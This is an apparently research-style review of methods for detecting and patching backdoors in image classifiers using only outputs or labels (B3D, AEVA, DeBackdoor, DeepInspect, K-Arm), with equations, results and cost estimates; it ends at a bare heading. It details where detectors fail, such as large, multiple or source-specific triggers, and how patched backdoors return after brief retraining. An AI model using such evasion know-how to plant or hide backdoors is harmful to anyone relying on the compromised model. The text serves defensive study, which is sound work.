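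B3D also detected small triggers planted in other ways. It detected all 50 models with a 3×3 patch blended into the image at 20% strength, and 47 of 50 models from an attack that leaves poisoned images correctly labeled. The synthetic version detected all 50 models from the second attack. In a model with two triggers for one label, B3D recovered only one, as Neural Cleanse and TABOR had in similar tests.

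A backdoor trigger may be easier to find by random sampling than its small size suggests. Dong and colleagues took five models with single-pixel triggers, moved the trigger to every position in the image, and found that it worked in many positions besides the original. A search that draws masks at random therefore has many chances to find a working trigger.

### AEVA: looking for a peak when only labels are visible

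B3D fails if the service returns only the predicted label, because most changes to a weak trigger leave every label unchanged and the inspector cannot tell whether a change helped. AEVA, by Guo, Li and Liu, instead computes many adversarial perturbations for each label and examines their shape, without trying to recover the trigger. Each perturbation is a small change that makes the model assign that label to one image.

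They justify the switch with an inequality. If $\mu = m \odot \Delta$ is the visible part of a trigger, stamping it on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = x + \mu - m \odot x$$

Simply adding $\mu$ to the image leaves out the last term. Pixel values are at most 1, so the L1 norm of that term is at most the number of pixels in the mask. If a change of one unit in the image alters the loss by no more than $C$, then

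$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\big(f(x'_i), t\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i + \mu), t\big) + C\,\lVert\mu\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\mu\rVert_0$ counts the changed pixels. A small perturbation that succeeds when added to the images therefore also keeps the loss of a stamped trigger low. Counting pixels makes the search very hard, so AEVA penalises the L1 norm instead.

Perturbations for single images can be tiny in any model, so AEVA measures their concentration instead of their size. In a clean model, the perturbation should spread over whatever pixels help make the image look like the target label. In a backdoored model, changing the few pixels where the trigger belongs has an outsized effect, so the perturbation should be concentrated there.

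Guo, Li and Liu prove that this happens in a linear model, and on average in a simple kernel model, as the number of poisoned training examples grows without limit. The proofs do not cover deep networks, and in the experiments only about 10% of the training data was poisoned. The evidence for AEVA therefore comes mainly from their observations of trained networks.

### Why taking the maximum helps

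Guo, Li and Liu measure how concentrated each perturbation is by dividing it by its L1 norm and taking the largest value, which they call the adversarial peak. They computed 1,000 perturbations for infected labels and 1,000 for uninfected labels in a CIFAR-10 network. Some peaks for infected labels were far higher than any for uninfected labels, but about 47% of the infected-label peaks fell within the uninfected range. Some images are so easy to move to another label that the search succeeds without using the backdoor.

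One image is therefore almost as likely to miss the backdoor as to reveal it. But the inspector needs only one revealing image. Let $T$ be the highest peak among uninfected labels. If the images behave independently, the chance that all $k$ peaks for an infected label stay below $T$ is

$$P\big(\max\{\mu^1_{\max}, \dots, \mu^k_{\max}\} < T\big) = 0.47^k$$

With six images, this is $0.47^6 \approx 0.01$, so the largest peak reveals the label about 99% of the time. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of clean labels, but much less, because their peaks have no long upper tail. The calculation treats the images as independent, which is an idealisation because they all pass through the same network.

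The full method uses 40 clean images from every label. To score one label, it perturbs the images from every other label towards it, takes the largest peak for each of those other labels, and sums these peaks. It then applies the MAD test to the scores, this time looking for an abnormally large one. Guo, Li and Liu set the cutoff at an anomaly index of 4 after trying it on separate infected and clean models. An inspector with a single suspect model may not have such models.

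### Getting a gradient from labels

AEVA still needs gradients to compute the perturbations, and it estimates them from labels alone. A label changes only at the boundary between two regions of the classifier, so the inspector must first move the image there. AEVA blends the image $x$ with an image $x_t$ that the model already assigns to the target label:

$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x_t$$

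A binary search finds the value of $\alpha$ at which the prediction switches. AEVA then adds small random changes $u_1, \dots, u_N$ to the blended image and records $S_j = 1$ if the model returns the target label and $S_j = -1$ if it returns another. The estimate is

$$\tilde{\nabla} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(S_j - \bar{S}\big)\,u_j$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average answer. Changes that led to the target label pull the estimate towards themselves, and the others push it away. Far from the boundary, every answer would be the same and the estimate would be zero. Earlier work on attacks had proved that the average estimate points in the direction of the true gradient as the random changes become very small. Guo, Li and Liu use 200 of them for each estimate.

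### How accurate AEVA is

Guo, Li and Liu tested AEVA on 240 infected and 240 clean models for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels and 64×64-pixel images. They used four attacks: BadNets patches, nearly transparent 4×4 squares ("watermark"), triggers added without changing the training labels ("label-consistent"), and hard-to-see triggers ("invisible"). For an infected model, AEVA's result counts as correct only if it flags the infected label and no other.

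| Models tested | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, BadNets | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Infected, watermark | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Infected, label-consistent | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Infected, invisible | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All infected | 91.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

This standard is much stricter than the one Dong and colleagues apply to B3D. Under the stricter standard, B3D would detect only 71 of the 129 infected GTSRB models. For BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, AEVA was 91.5% accurate over infected and clean models together, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, AEVA was 97.9% accurate and Neural Cleanse 91.6%. The gradient-based detector from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* was more accurate than both, at about 99% on each dataset.

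On TinyImageNet, AEVA detected most BadNets backdoors with images from only eight of the 200 labels. It worked best with at least 32 images from each label it used.

### Where AEVA fails

AEVA works only when the trigger is small and the infected label is unusual. On TinyImageNet, it was at least 71.7% accurate for triggers smaller than 14×14 pixels (less than 5% of the image), but it could not identify the infected label when triggers were larger. With a larger trigger, the perturbation spreads over more pixels and no single pixel stands out.

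Guo, Li and Liu reply that large triggers are conspicuous. That is a good answer if a person looks at the inputs, but a camera may feed a model automatically with nobody looking. Their reply is stronger for faint patterns that cover the whole image. A model with such a backdoor must react to a slight change in every pixel, so it should also react to noise. When they added weak random noise to ordinary images, a model with this kind of trigger misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for a clean model, so a simple noise test would expose the backdoor. The test is much less effective for a faint 16×16 patch, which raised the figure to only 6.4%.

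AEVA has the same trouble with several infected labels as Neural Cleanse, because both compare labels with the MAD test. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 78.3% accurate with fewer than three infected labels out of ten and became unreliable beyond that.

Using several triggers for one label also weakens the peak, since each image's perturbation can be spread among them. In TinyImageNet models, accuracy fell to 81.7% with two triggers and 48.3% with three. Summing the five largest values of each perturbation, instead of using only the largest, raised these figures to 93.3% and 88.3% without reducing accuracy on uninfected labels. This fix was a response to a known failure, so an attacker who knows about it could presumably spread the backdoor further.

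### DeBackdoor: searching through known types of trigger

B3D and AEVA compare a model's labels with one another. DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, tests each label separately, checking whether any trigger of a given type reaches a high attack success rate. It needs a small set of clean images and the probabilities of all labels, which is more access than AEVA needs, although Popovic and colleagues group the two methods together.

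The attack success rate is a poor guide for a search because it moves only when some image changes its label. Popovic and colleagues therefore smooth it. For an image with the candidate trigger, let $\delta$ be the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. The smoothed rate over $b$ images is

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

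Suppose a change to the trigger moves $\delta$ from −0.2 to −0.05 for some image. The prediction stays the same, so the ordinary success rate does not change. With $\lambda = 10$, the image's contribution to the smoothed rate rises from 0.12 to 0.38. As $\lambda$ grows, the smoothed rate approaches the ordinary one, so when $\lambda$ is very large it also barely changes with such improvements.

Popovic and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.6$ worked best, but their reported results don't fit their formula with this setting. A difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so the smoothed rate can't exceed 0.65, yet they report values up to 99.9% and use a cutoff of 95%. They may have used the model's raw scores, from which it computes the probabilities, or another $\lambda$ for the final judgment. Access to the probabilities would be enough in either case, because the difference between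 two raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

To find a trigger, DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing:

1. It starts with a random trigger of the chosen type.
2. It makes a random change, for example to a patch's position, shape or one of its pixels.
3. It keeps the change if the smoothed success rate rises. If the rate falls, it still keeps the change with a certain probability.
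4. It lowers that probability as the search goes on, and repeats the process for up to 10,000 steps.

Accepting some bad changes early lets the search escape local optima. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing reaches the best solution if it runs long enough, but the proofs don't guarantee that 10,000 steps suffice.

### Templates take the place of comparison

Because clean models also have triggers with high success rates, DeBackdoor limits its search to templates. If a template allows only weak triggers, a high success rate suggests a backdoor. The patch template covers the position, size and colours of a patch. Other templates cover patterns blended into the whole image, colour filters, and warping, which bends the image slightly according to a small grid of numbers.

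Popovic and colleagues let DeBackdoor search for strong triggers in models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, patches could be as large as 10×10 pixels in a 28×28 image, and patches of that size can overwrite the digit. In clean models, the search placed its triggers in the middle of the image, where the digit is. When it returned the wrong target label for a backdoored model, the label was always 8, a digit that other digits can easily turn into.

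This lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for patches on MNIST to 0.9. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation. DeBackdoor reached 1.0 for patches on the other three datasets and for blended triggers on all four. It did better than B3D, AEVA and all 39 entries in the competition.

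A separate set of models shows the results by type of trigger. The three right-hand columns are for backdoors that respond only to images from one source label:

| Dataset | Patch | Blended | Filter | Patch, one source | Blended, one source | Filter, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 76% | 74% |
| ImageNet-R, 20 categories | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
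| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The figures are the shares of infected models that DeBackdoor detected, with false alarms on at most 4% of clean models. Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% of the backdoors with a single source label, even though it uses gradients. Popovic and colleagues attribute such failures to the older methods' assumptions, not to their level of access to the model. A search for one trigger that works on every image will miss a backdoor whose trigger fails on most images, regardless of how much access the search has.

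### Why DeBackdoor beats B3D and AEVA

The gap was widest for WaNet, an attack that warps images. DeBackdoor separated infected from clean models perfectly on three datasets, while AEVA performed close to chance and B3D beat chance only on MNIST. This comparison favours DeBackdoor because its template has the same form as the attack, including the grid sizes from the original WaNet paper, whereas B3D searches for a patch, which cannot reproduce a warp.

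Popovic and colleagues also credit the smoothed objective and simulated annealing. Their experiments support the role of smoothing in DeBackdoor, whose AUROC fell when they made the objective less smooth. Smoothing explains less about B3D, which minimises the cross-entropy loss. That loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, although they describe B3D's objective as similarly abrupt.

The templates also catch some attacks that do not match them exactly. LIRA computes different faint noise for every image, but a search for a single noise pattern still separated infected from clean models perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0), because the infected models had also learned to respond to fixed patterns. An AUROC of 1.0 only means that some cutoff would have worked. On CIFAR-10, the average smoothed success rate was 75.0% in infected models and 15.8% in clean ones, so the usual cutoff of 95% would have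 missed some infected models. An inspector with a single model has no others from which to learn a better cutoff.

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a template for it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, warns that tests based on a model's outputs may also miss a trigger that changes only the size of the raw scores or hardly changes the output at all.

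REStore (2024) explores another form of random search, rare event simulation, which reaches a very unlikely outcome through a series of less unlikely ones. A random pattern that activates a backdoor would be such an outcome. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites REStore in its study of how many queries it takes to recover a backdoor.

### The later method by DeepInspect's co-authors

Chen and Koushanfar, who worked on DeepInspect, also worked on the 2022 method by Zhang and colleagues. Although its listed input is a model file that includes the architecture and weights, the algorithm only runs the model forwards and reads the predicted label and its raw score, without computing gradients. An online service that returned the top label and its probability would supply nearly the same information, though the inspector would have to choose a new threshold for the score. Unlike DeepInspect,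 the method needs example images for every label.

The method tests simple candidate triggers instead of optimising one. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger's size and colour mattered most, and that a plain square could stand in for most other shapes. The method therefore places squares of nine sizes at the centres of the image's four quarters, all in one random colour, and counts how often the model confidently returns a wrong label. It reports a backdoor if the count is high enough and otherwise tries another colour. If it finds no patch trigger, it tests five photo filters from a known list.

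Testing one random colour exposed 54% of the infected models. If the attempts were independent, four colours would expose $1 - 0.46^4$, or about 96%. AEVA's maximum over several images works the same way. More attempts also create more chances to wrongly flag clean models, and accuracy fell after the fourth colour. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the clean models they wrongly flagged contain natural backdoors that nobody planted.

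On the 288 TrojAI models, the method had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.910 for ABS, a white-box method that stimulates individual neurons to see which ones control the output. Forward queries can therefore nearly match white-box access when the inspector knows what kinds of trigger to expect. Zhang and colleagues knew that every trigger was either a polygon of uniform colour or one of the five filters. In this paper they still describe DeepInspect as black-box and Neural Cleanse as white-box, without addressing the fact that both require gradients.

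## How is a backdoored model patched once its target label is known?

A customer who finds a backdoor can reject the model, but Wang and colleagues point out that this isn't always practical. Someone with an unusual task may have no other supplier and may lack the data to train a replacement. The alternative is to patch the model by retraining it briefly so that the trigger stops working and accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same.

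The inspection has already produced most of what a patch needs, namely the target label and a candidate trigger. The inspector stamps the candidate on some images, keeps their correct labels, and continues training on a mixture of images with and without the trigger:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_x, f_\theta(x)\big) + \sum_{x \in S} \ell\big(y_x, f_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta))\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_x$ is the correct label of image $x$, $X$ is the set of images without the trigger, and $S$ is the set of images that receive it. This training resembles the BadNets attack, except that the stamped images keep their correct labels. The first sum preserves ordinary accuracy. The second is large while the model assigns stamped images to the target label, so gradient descent changes the weights that connect the pattern to that label.

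### Unlearning in Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues call this method unlearning. They take 10% of the original training data, stamp the candidate trigger on a fifth of it, and train for one epoch, a single pass through the images. For PubFig, a small face-recognition dataset, they use all the training data. They also tried the attacker's own trigger and clean images alone, to see how much the candidate contributes. The table shows the attack success rate of the attacker's trigger in each case:

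| Infected model | Before patching | Patched with candidate trigger | Patched with attacker's trigger | Retrained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| VGGFace, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| VGGFace, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

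The first four models have BadNets backdoors, which training on clean images alone barely weakens, so the stamped images matter for these models. The two VGGFace models have Trojaning backdoors, and training on clean images removes most or all of their effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojaning attack depends on a few neurons that ordinary training soon resets, while BadNets changes every layer.

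Patching lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, with the largest drop on GTSRB. It raised the accuracy of the VGGFace models from about 71% to 79%, slightly above the 77.2% they had before the attack.

Also patching labels that were wrongly flagged as infected reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. An owner could therefore patch every label without first deciding which are infected. Wang and colleagues did this with a traffic-sign model in which all 43 labels had backdoors, and the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%.

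*Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that unlearning works only if the candidate closely resembles the attacker's trigger. The VGGFace square provides little evidence about how close the match must be. Unlearning worked there even though the candidate was much smaller than the trigger and in a different place, but clean images alone had nearly the same effect on that model.

### DeepInspect's patch

Chen and colleagues patch without any clean data. They reuse the images from model inversion and the generator from the detection stage, which can produce many different triggers for the infected label:

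1. They add generated triggers to 15% of the reconstructed images and keep the label for which they reconstructed each image.
2. They set aside another 10% of the images for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
3. They retrain the model on the reconstructed and stamped images for ten epochs, using its original loss function.

With five images per label, as in their timing experiments, they would stamp only seven or eight images for MNIST but nearly 2,000 for VGGFace. In the results, a deviation factor above 2 counts as suspicious:

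| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Deviation factor before | Deviation factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 7.4% | 3.59 | 1.56 |
| GTSRB | 96.1% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 8.8% | 3.15 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-18 (top five) | 85.9% | 86.6% | 98.3% | 9.4% | 3.82 | 1.67 |
| VGGFace, square | 70.8% | 70.1% | 99.9% | 9.7% | 6.91 | 1.79 |
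| VGGFace, watermark | 71.4% | 70.9% | 97.4% | 8.9% | 6.68 | 1.82 |

Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, so the reconstructed images were good enough to retrain on. Chen and colleagues add that clean data would lower the attack success rate further, to about 3%, but they don't give figures for individual models.

They also don't report what happens if they retrain on the reconstructed images without any triggers. This matters most for VGGFace, where Wang and colleagues reached 10.9% and 0% with clean images alone, so the generated triggers may have contributed little. The MNIST and GTSRB results are better evidence that the triggers help, because ordinary retraining hardly weakened the BadNets backdoors in Wang and colleagues' models.

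### What a success rate of 7 to 10% means

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates close to chance on clean models: about 10% with ten labels, 1% with 100 and 0.5% with 200. The 7.4% on MNIST could therefore be harmless if Chen and colleagues included images of the target digit in their test.

The same explanation does not hold for the larger models. With 2,622 labels, chance is about 0.04%. The 9.7% for the VGGFace square is roughly 250 times that, so the patch weakened this backdoor but did not remove it.

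In a building with face recognition at the door, about one in ten people wearing the trigger would still pass as the target person. An attacker can also try more than once, and seven independent attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts with the same face aren't independent, but the attacker could vary the lighting and the angle, or send someone else. That risk is too high for a door lock, though it might be tolerable in an app that sorts holiday photos.

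### Passing the same detector again

All five patched models had deviation factors below 2, but this result is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models are safe to deploy. DeepInspect compares triggers that succeed at least 95% of the time, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger still works on one image in ten. The patch also trains the model to resist the kind of trigger that DeepInspect generates, so inspecting the patched model with DeepInspect is not an independent test.

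Such a check can be very misleading, as it was for pruning, Wang and colleagues' other patching method. Pruning ranks neurons by how much more strongly they respond to images with the candidate trigger than to clean ones, then sets the output of the highest-ranked neurons to zero. In the VGGFace model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the candidate's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. An inspector, who has only the candidate to test with, would have concluded that the patch had worked.

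Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor can survive even if the inspector knows the real trigger. They retrained models on correctly labelled images containing that trigger, which brought the trigger's success rate close to chance for three of four attacks. They then searched for other small changes that move an image's internal representation in the direction the trigger had moved it. These changes often still made the model predict the target label.

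But they computed a separate change for each image, and such changes can fool clean models too. They don't report how often the same search succeeds on a clean model, so their results don't establish that the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor.

### Two backdoors on one label

TABOR only restores triggers, so Guo and colleagues patch models with the unlearning step from Neural Cleanse. They used it on two models, one trained on GTSRB and one on ImageNet, each with two triggers for the same label. The first search had recovered only one trigger in each model. They patched each model against that trigger and searched again. TABOR then found the second trigger in the GTSRB model but not in the ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither.

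Guo and colleagues suggest that with large images, the search can find too many patterns other than the trigger, and that models trained on such images may need a better patching method. If the owner of the ImageNet model had repeated the inspection until it found nothing more, they would have stopped too early.

Wang and colleagues had more success with repeated patching. They planted nine triggers for one label in a GTSRB model, each a white square in a different position. Three rounds of detection and patching brought the success rates of all nine below 5%, so training against one square must have weakened the model's response to others. This may depend on the squares having the same shape and colour.

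### Whether patched backdoors return

More recent tests cover a wider range of attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) patched CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse, using 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate fell to 1.4% for BadNets and to zero for a pattern blended into the whole image. But it stayed at 99.6% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images and keeps their correct labels. Training on the candidate triggers does not help if the search can't reproduce the real one.

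An apparently successful patch can be easy to undo. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained patched models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate returned to about 82% after a patch that prunes neurons and 85% after one that fine-tunes the model. Clean models didn't learn the backdoor from the same few images, so the patched models must have retained part of it. Models patched using the attacker's real trigger also resisted relearning the backdoor.

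Zhu and colleagues repeated this test with ten attacks. They included BTI-DBF, a newer patching method that also trains a network to generate triggers, and their own method, which retrains the model on changes that imitate the backdoor while preserving the content of the image. The average attack success rates were:

| Patch | After patching | After brief retraining on poisoned images | With perturbations learned from queries |
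|---|---|---|---|
| Generated triggers (BTI-DBF) | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| Attacker's real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

For BadNets alone, BTI-DBF lowered the attack success rate to 5.4%, but retraining raised it to 88.6%. After patching with the real trigger, the rate stayed at zero even when the model was retrained. DeepInspect was not part of these tests, but its patch leaves a similar residue and uses no clean data, so there is little reason to expect it to last longer. Zhu and colleagues' method is much more durable but lowers average accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%.

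The retraining attack requires some influence over later training, which an attacker could have if the customer adapts the patched model using images from the internet. The last column of the table shows results for an attack by Min and colleagues that leaves the weights unchanged and adds small, image-specific perturbations to the input. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for perturbations that work on a model patched with the real trigger. This penalty makes their evidence of a surviving backdoor stronger than that of Abad and colleagues.

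Min and colleagues attribute the relapse to the small change most patches make to the weights, which a few training steps can undo. Patching with the real trigger changes the weights more. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) finds a similar weakness in models that combine images and text, where as few as 50 poisoned examples restored backdoors after pruning.

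*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains the model on triggers drawn from a distribution, much as DeepInspect's patch does. It requires the model's predictions and internal representations to stay the same when a trigger appears. It also penalises large changes to the weights to protect ordinary accuracy. If Min and colleagues are right, that penalty could make the backdoor easier to restore.

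### Rejecting inputs when the weights are out of reach

All these patches change the model's weights. A customer who uses a model through an online service can't change them, even if an inspection through the same service has found the backdoor. Only the vendor, who may be the attacker, can patch the model.

Dong and colleagues therefore leave the model as it is and reject suspicious inputs. Their filter stamps the candidate trigger $(m, p)$ found by B3D on each incoming image and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

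$$S(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(A(x,m,p))\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model has two labels and gives the target label a probability of 1% for a clean image. If stamping raises this to 99%, $S$ is about 4.5. An image that already contains the attacker's trigger might go from 99% to 98%, which makes $S$ only 0.003. The filter rejects images with a low $S$.

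Dong and colleagues measured how well $S$ separates triggered from clean images by its AUROC, here the probability that a random triggered image has a lower $S$ than a random clean one:

| Source of the candidate trigger, or other filter | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| B3D with synthetic images | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
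| TABOR | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Kernel density | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| STRIP | 0.933 | 0.494 | 0.713 |

The source of the candidate trigger hardly matters, and all four beat the two filters that don't use one. STRIP, which blends each input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, did no better than guessing on GTSRB.

The filter might reject genuine images of the target label. If the target is "stop", the model already classifies a real stop sign as "stop", so stamping the trigger on it changes little. Each label has a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, so if the filter couldn't distinguish genuine target images from triggered ones at all, its AUROC there would be at most about 0.95. The reported AUROC is 0.996, so either genuine target images have a slightly higher $S$ than triggered images or the test left them out, and Dong and colleagues don't say which.

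The filter also needs a cutoff, which the customer can set using clean images, and a second query for every input. It has to run for as long as the model is in use, and it works only against triggers that resemble the candidate closely enough for the model to respond to both the same way.

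## How does the cost compare with white-box inspection?

An inspection requires computing time, queries to the model, and certain data and access, such as clean images or the model's weights. An inspector can often substitute one of these for another. DeepInspect uses computing time to reconstruct images because it has no clean ones, and methods that work from outputs alone use queries in place of gradients. If the inspector has a local copy of the model, a query only takes computing time. An online service may also charge for each query or limit how many a customer can send.

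### DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on the same graphics card

Chen and colleagues timed both methods on one Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card. They report how much faster one method was than the other, not how many hours each took. Both times include model inversion, since both methods ran on reconstructed images. The last column below converts their ratios into a common unit, the average time Neural Cleanse spent on one label of the same model:

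| Model | Labels | Faster method | DeepInspect's total time, in Neural Cleanse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | Neural Cleanse, 1.7 times | 17 |
| GTSRB | 43 | Neural Cleanse, 1.2 times | 52 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | DeepInspect, 5.3 times | 189 |
| VGGFace | 2,622 | DeepInspect, 9.7 times | 270 |

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label, so its time grows in proportion to the number of labels. DeepInspect trains one generator for all labels, which takes a long time even for ten labels, but each additional label adds relatively little. VGGFace has 262 times as many labels as MNIST, yet in this unit DeepInspect takes only 16 times as long. The two methods would be equally fast somewhere between 43 and 1,000 labels, a range that Chen and colleagues did not test.

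The shared generator explains only part of the speed-up. For ResNet-18 and VGGFace, DeepInspect also used an auto-encoder, so the generator only had to produce a short code. Chen and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse can't use an auto-encoder because it recovers the mask and the pattern separately. They don't report how long DeepInspect takes on these models without the auto-encoder, so the results don't show how much of the speed-up comes from the auto-encoder and how much from the shared generator.

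DeepInspect can still be slow, even though it is faster than Neural Cleanse. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours on an ImageNet model. If DeepInspect were 5.3 times faster there too, it would need about ten hours, which fits Zhang and colleagues' complaint about its running time on large models.

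These timings don't measure the price of restricted access, because both methods used gradients.

### An estimate for TABOR

Guo and colleagues don't report a running time for TABOR in their 2019 paper, and neither do Dong and colleagues, who ran it on hundreds of models. But TABOR's formula allows a rough comparison with Neural Cleanse, because most of the computation in both methods is running images through the model and backpropagating the result.

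At each step, Neural Cleanse runs every image in the batch through the model once, with the candidate trigger stamped on it. TABOR runs every image a second time for its third penalty, with the area under the mask cut out. The fourth penalty adds only one image, the trigger on a blank background, and the penalties for size and scatter don't use the model. A TABOR step should therefore take about twice as long as a Neural Cleanse step.

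TABOR also searches label by label. If it needed as many steps as Neural Cleanse, it would take about 110 hours to inspect a model that Neural Cleanse inspects in 55. Its score adds some work, because the inspector has to measure three accuracies for each label, one of which requires finding the important pixels in the stamped images.

### Spending time on the most promising labels

A search that treats all labels equally spends most of its time on clean ones. Wang and colleagues proposed a shortcut for Neural Cleanse that stops after a few steps and continues only with the labels whose triggers are smallest. Shen and colleagues later found that this often discards the infected label. In one TrojAI model with 14 labels, they kept the five with the smallest triggers after ten steps, which excluded the infected label because its trigger was still larger than most of the others. On the training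 sets of the first four TrojAI rounds, the shortcut was only 58% accurate on average.

Their own method, K-Arm, postpones the decision. It takes its name from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must keep choosing which one to play next. In K-Arm, each label is a machine:

1. The method searches for a trigger for every label for two rounds. A round ends when it finds a smaller trigger that still works, or gives up.
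2. It then chooses one label per round, favouring labels whose triggers are small and have been shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a neglected label can get another chance.
3. It stops when it finds a sufficiently small trigger or runs out of time.

This works because a clean label's trigger may shrink quickly at first but then stops shrinking, while an infected label's trigger continues to shrink. In one model, the infected label's trigger stayed larger than many others until the fifth round.

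The time saved matters most for backdoors that respond only to images from one source label. To find these, an inspector must search for a trigger for every pair of source and target labels. With $N$ labels, that takes $N(N-1)$ searches, plus $N$ for backdoors that work on all images, or $N^2$ in total. A model with 23 labels needs 529 searches, and Neural Cleanse could not finish inspecting such a model within 15 hours. A model with 1,000 labels would need a million searches. If the ImageNet model that took 55 hours had 1,000 labels, each search took about 200 seconds, and a million would take more than six years.

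Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm is a few times to orders of magnitude faster than other optimisation-based methods, with the largest speedup for backdoors limited to one source label. They tested it on more than 4,000 TrojAI models, where it was also 31% more accurate than Neural Cleanse. It uses gradients and fewer than 20 clean images per label.

K-Arm saves computation by not completing the search for every label, so it lacks the full set of trigger sizes that the MAD test compares. Its stopping rule instead needs a maximum size for a trigger to count as small, and a suitable maximum depends on the image size and the task.

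An inspector with gradients and a few clean images can use K-Arm, which weakens the case for choosing DeepInspect for its speed. Chen and colleagues measured DeepInspect's speed-ups against a search that treats all labels equally, while K-Arm chooses labels by their trigger sizes. B3D can measure trigger sizes too, so the same method could also reduce the number of queries in a search without gradients.

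### What B3D pays for its gradient estimates

At each step, B3D draws 50 random masks and 50 random patterns and measures the loss of each on a batch of images. That makes 100 loss measurements per step. With $k$ samples for each estimate, $B$ images in a batch, $T$ steps and $N$ labels, the total number of queries is

$$Q = 2k \cdot B \cdot T \cdot N$$

Dong and colleagues report $k = 50$ but not the batch size or the number of steps, because they run the search until it converges. If we assume batches of 32 images and 1,000 steps, B3D needs 3.2 million queries per label, or 32 million for CIFAR-10, 138 million for GTSRB and 3.2 billion for a model with 1,000 labels. Through a service that answers 100 queries per second, the CIFAR-10 inspection would take almost four days.

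Each step of a white-box search such as Neural Cleanse runs the same batch forwards once and backwards once. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the step takes about as long as three forward passes, compared with 100 forward passes for a B3D step. On a local copy of the model, a B3D step would therefore take about 33 times as much computing as a Neural Cleanse step. B3D may also need more steps, because its estimates are noisy.

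Using 20 samples instead of 50 gave similar results, so an inspector could make 60% fewer queries. With too few samples, the estimates become so noisy that the search is unstable.

The version without clean images also needs queries to make synthetic ones. At 50 queries per image per step, the 1,000 synthetic images for CIFAR-10 take 50,000 queries per step. A hundred steps would add 5 million queries, far fewer than the 32 million for the trigger search. The inspector then needs no clean images, whereas B3D otherwise used 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 12,630 on GTSRB. B3D used only 500 on the ten ImageNet categories, so it may not need as many as it used on the other two datasets.

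### AEVA and DeBackdoor

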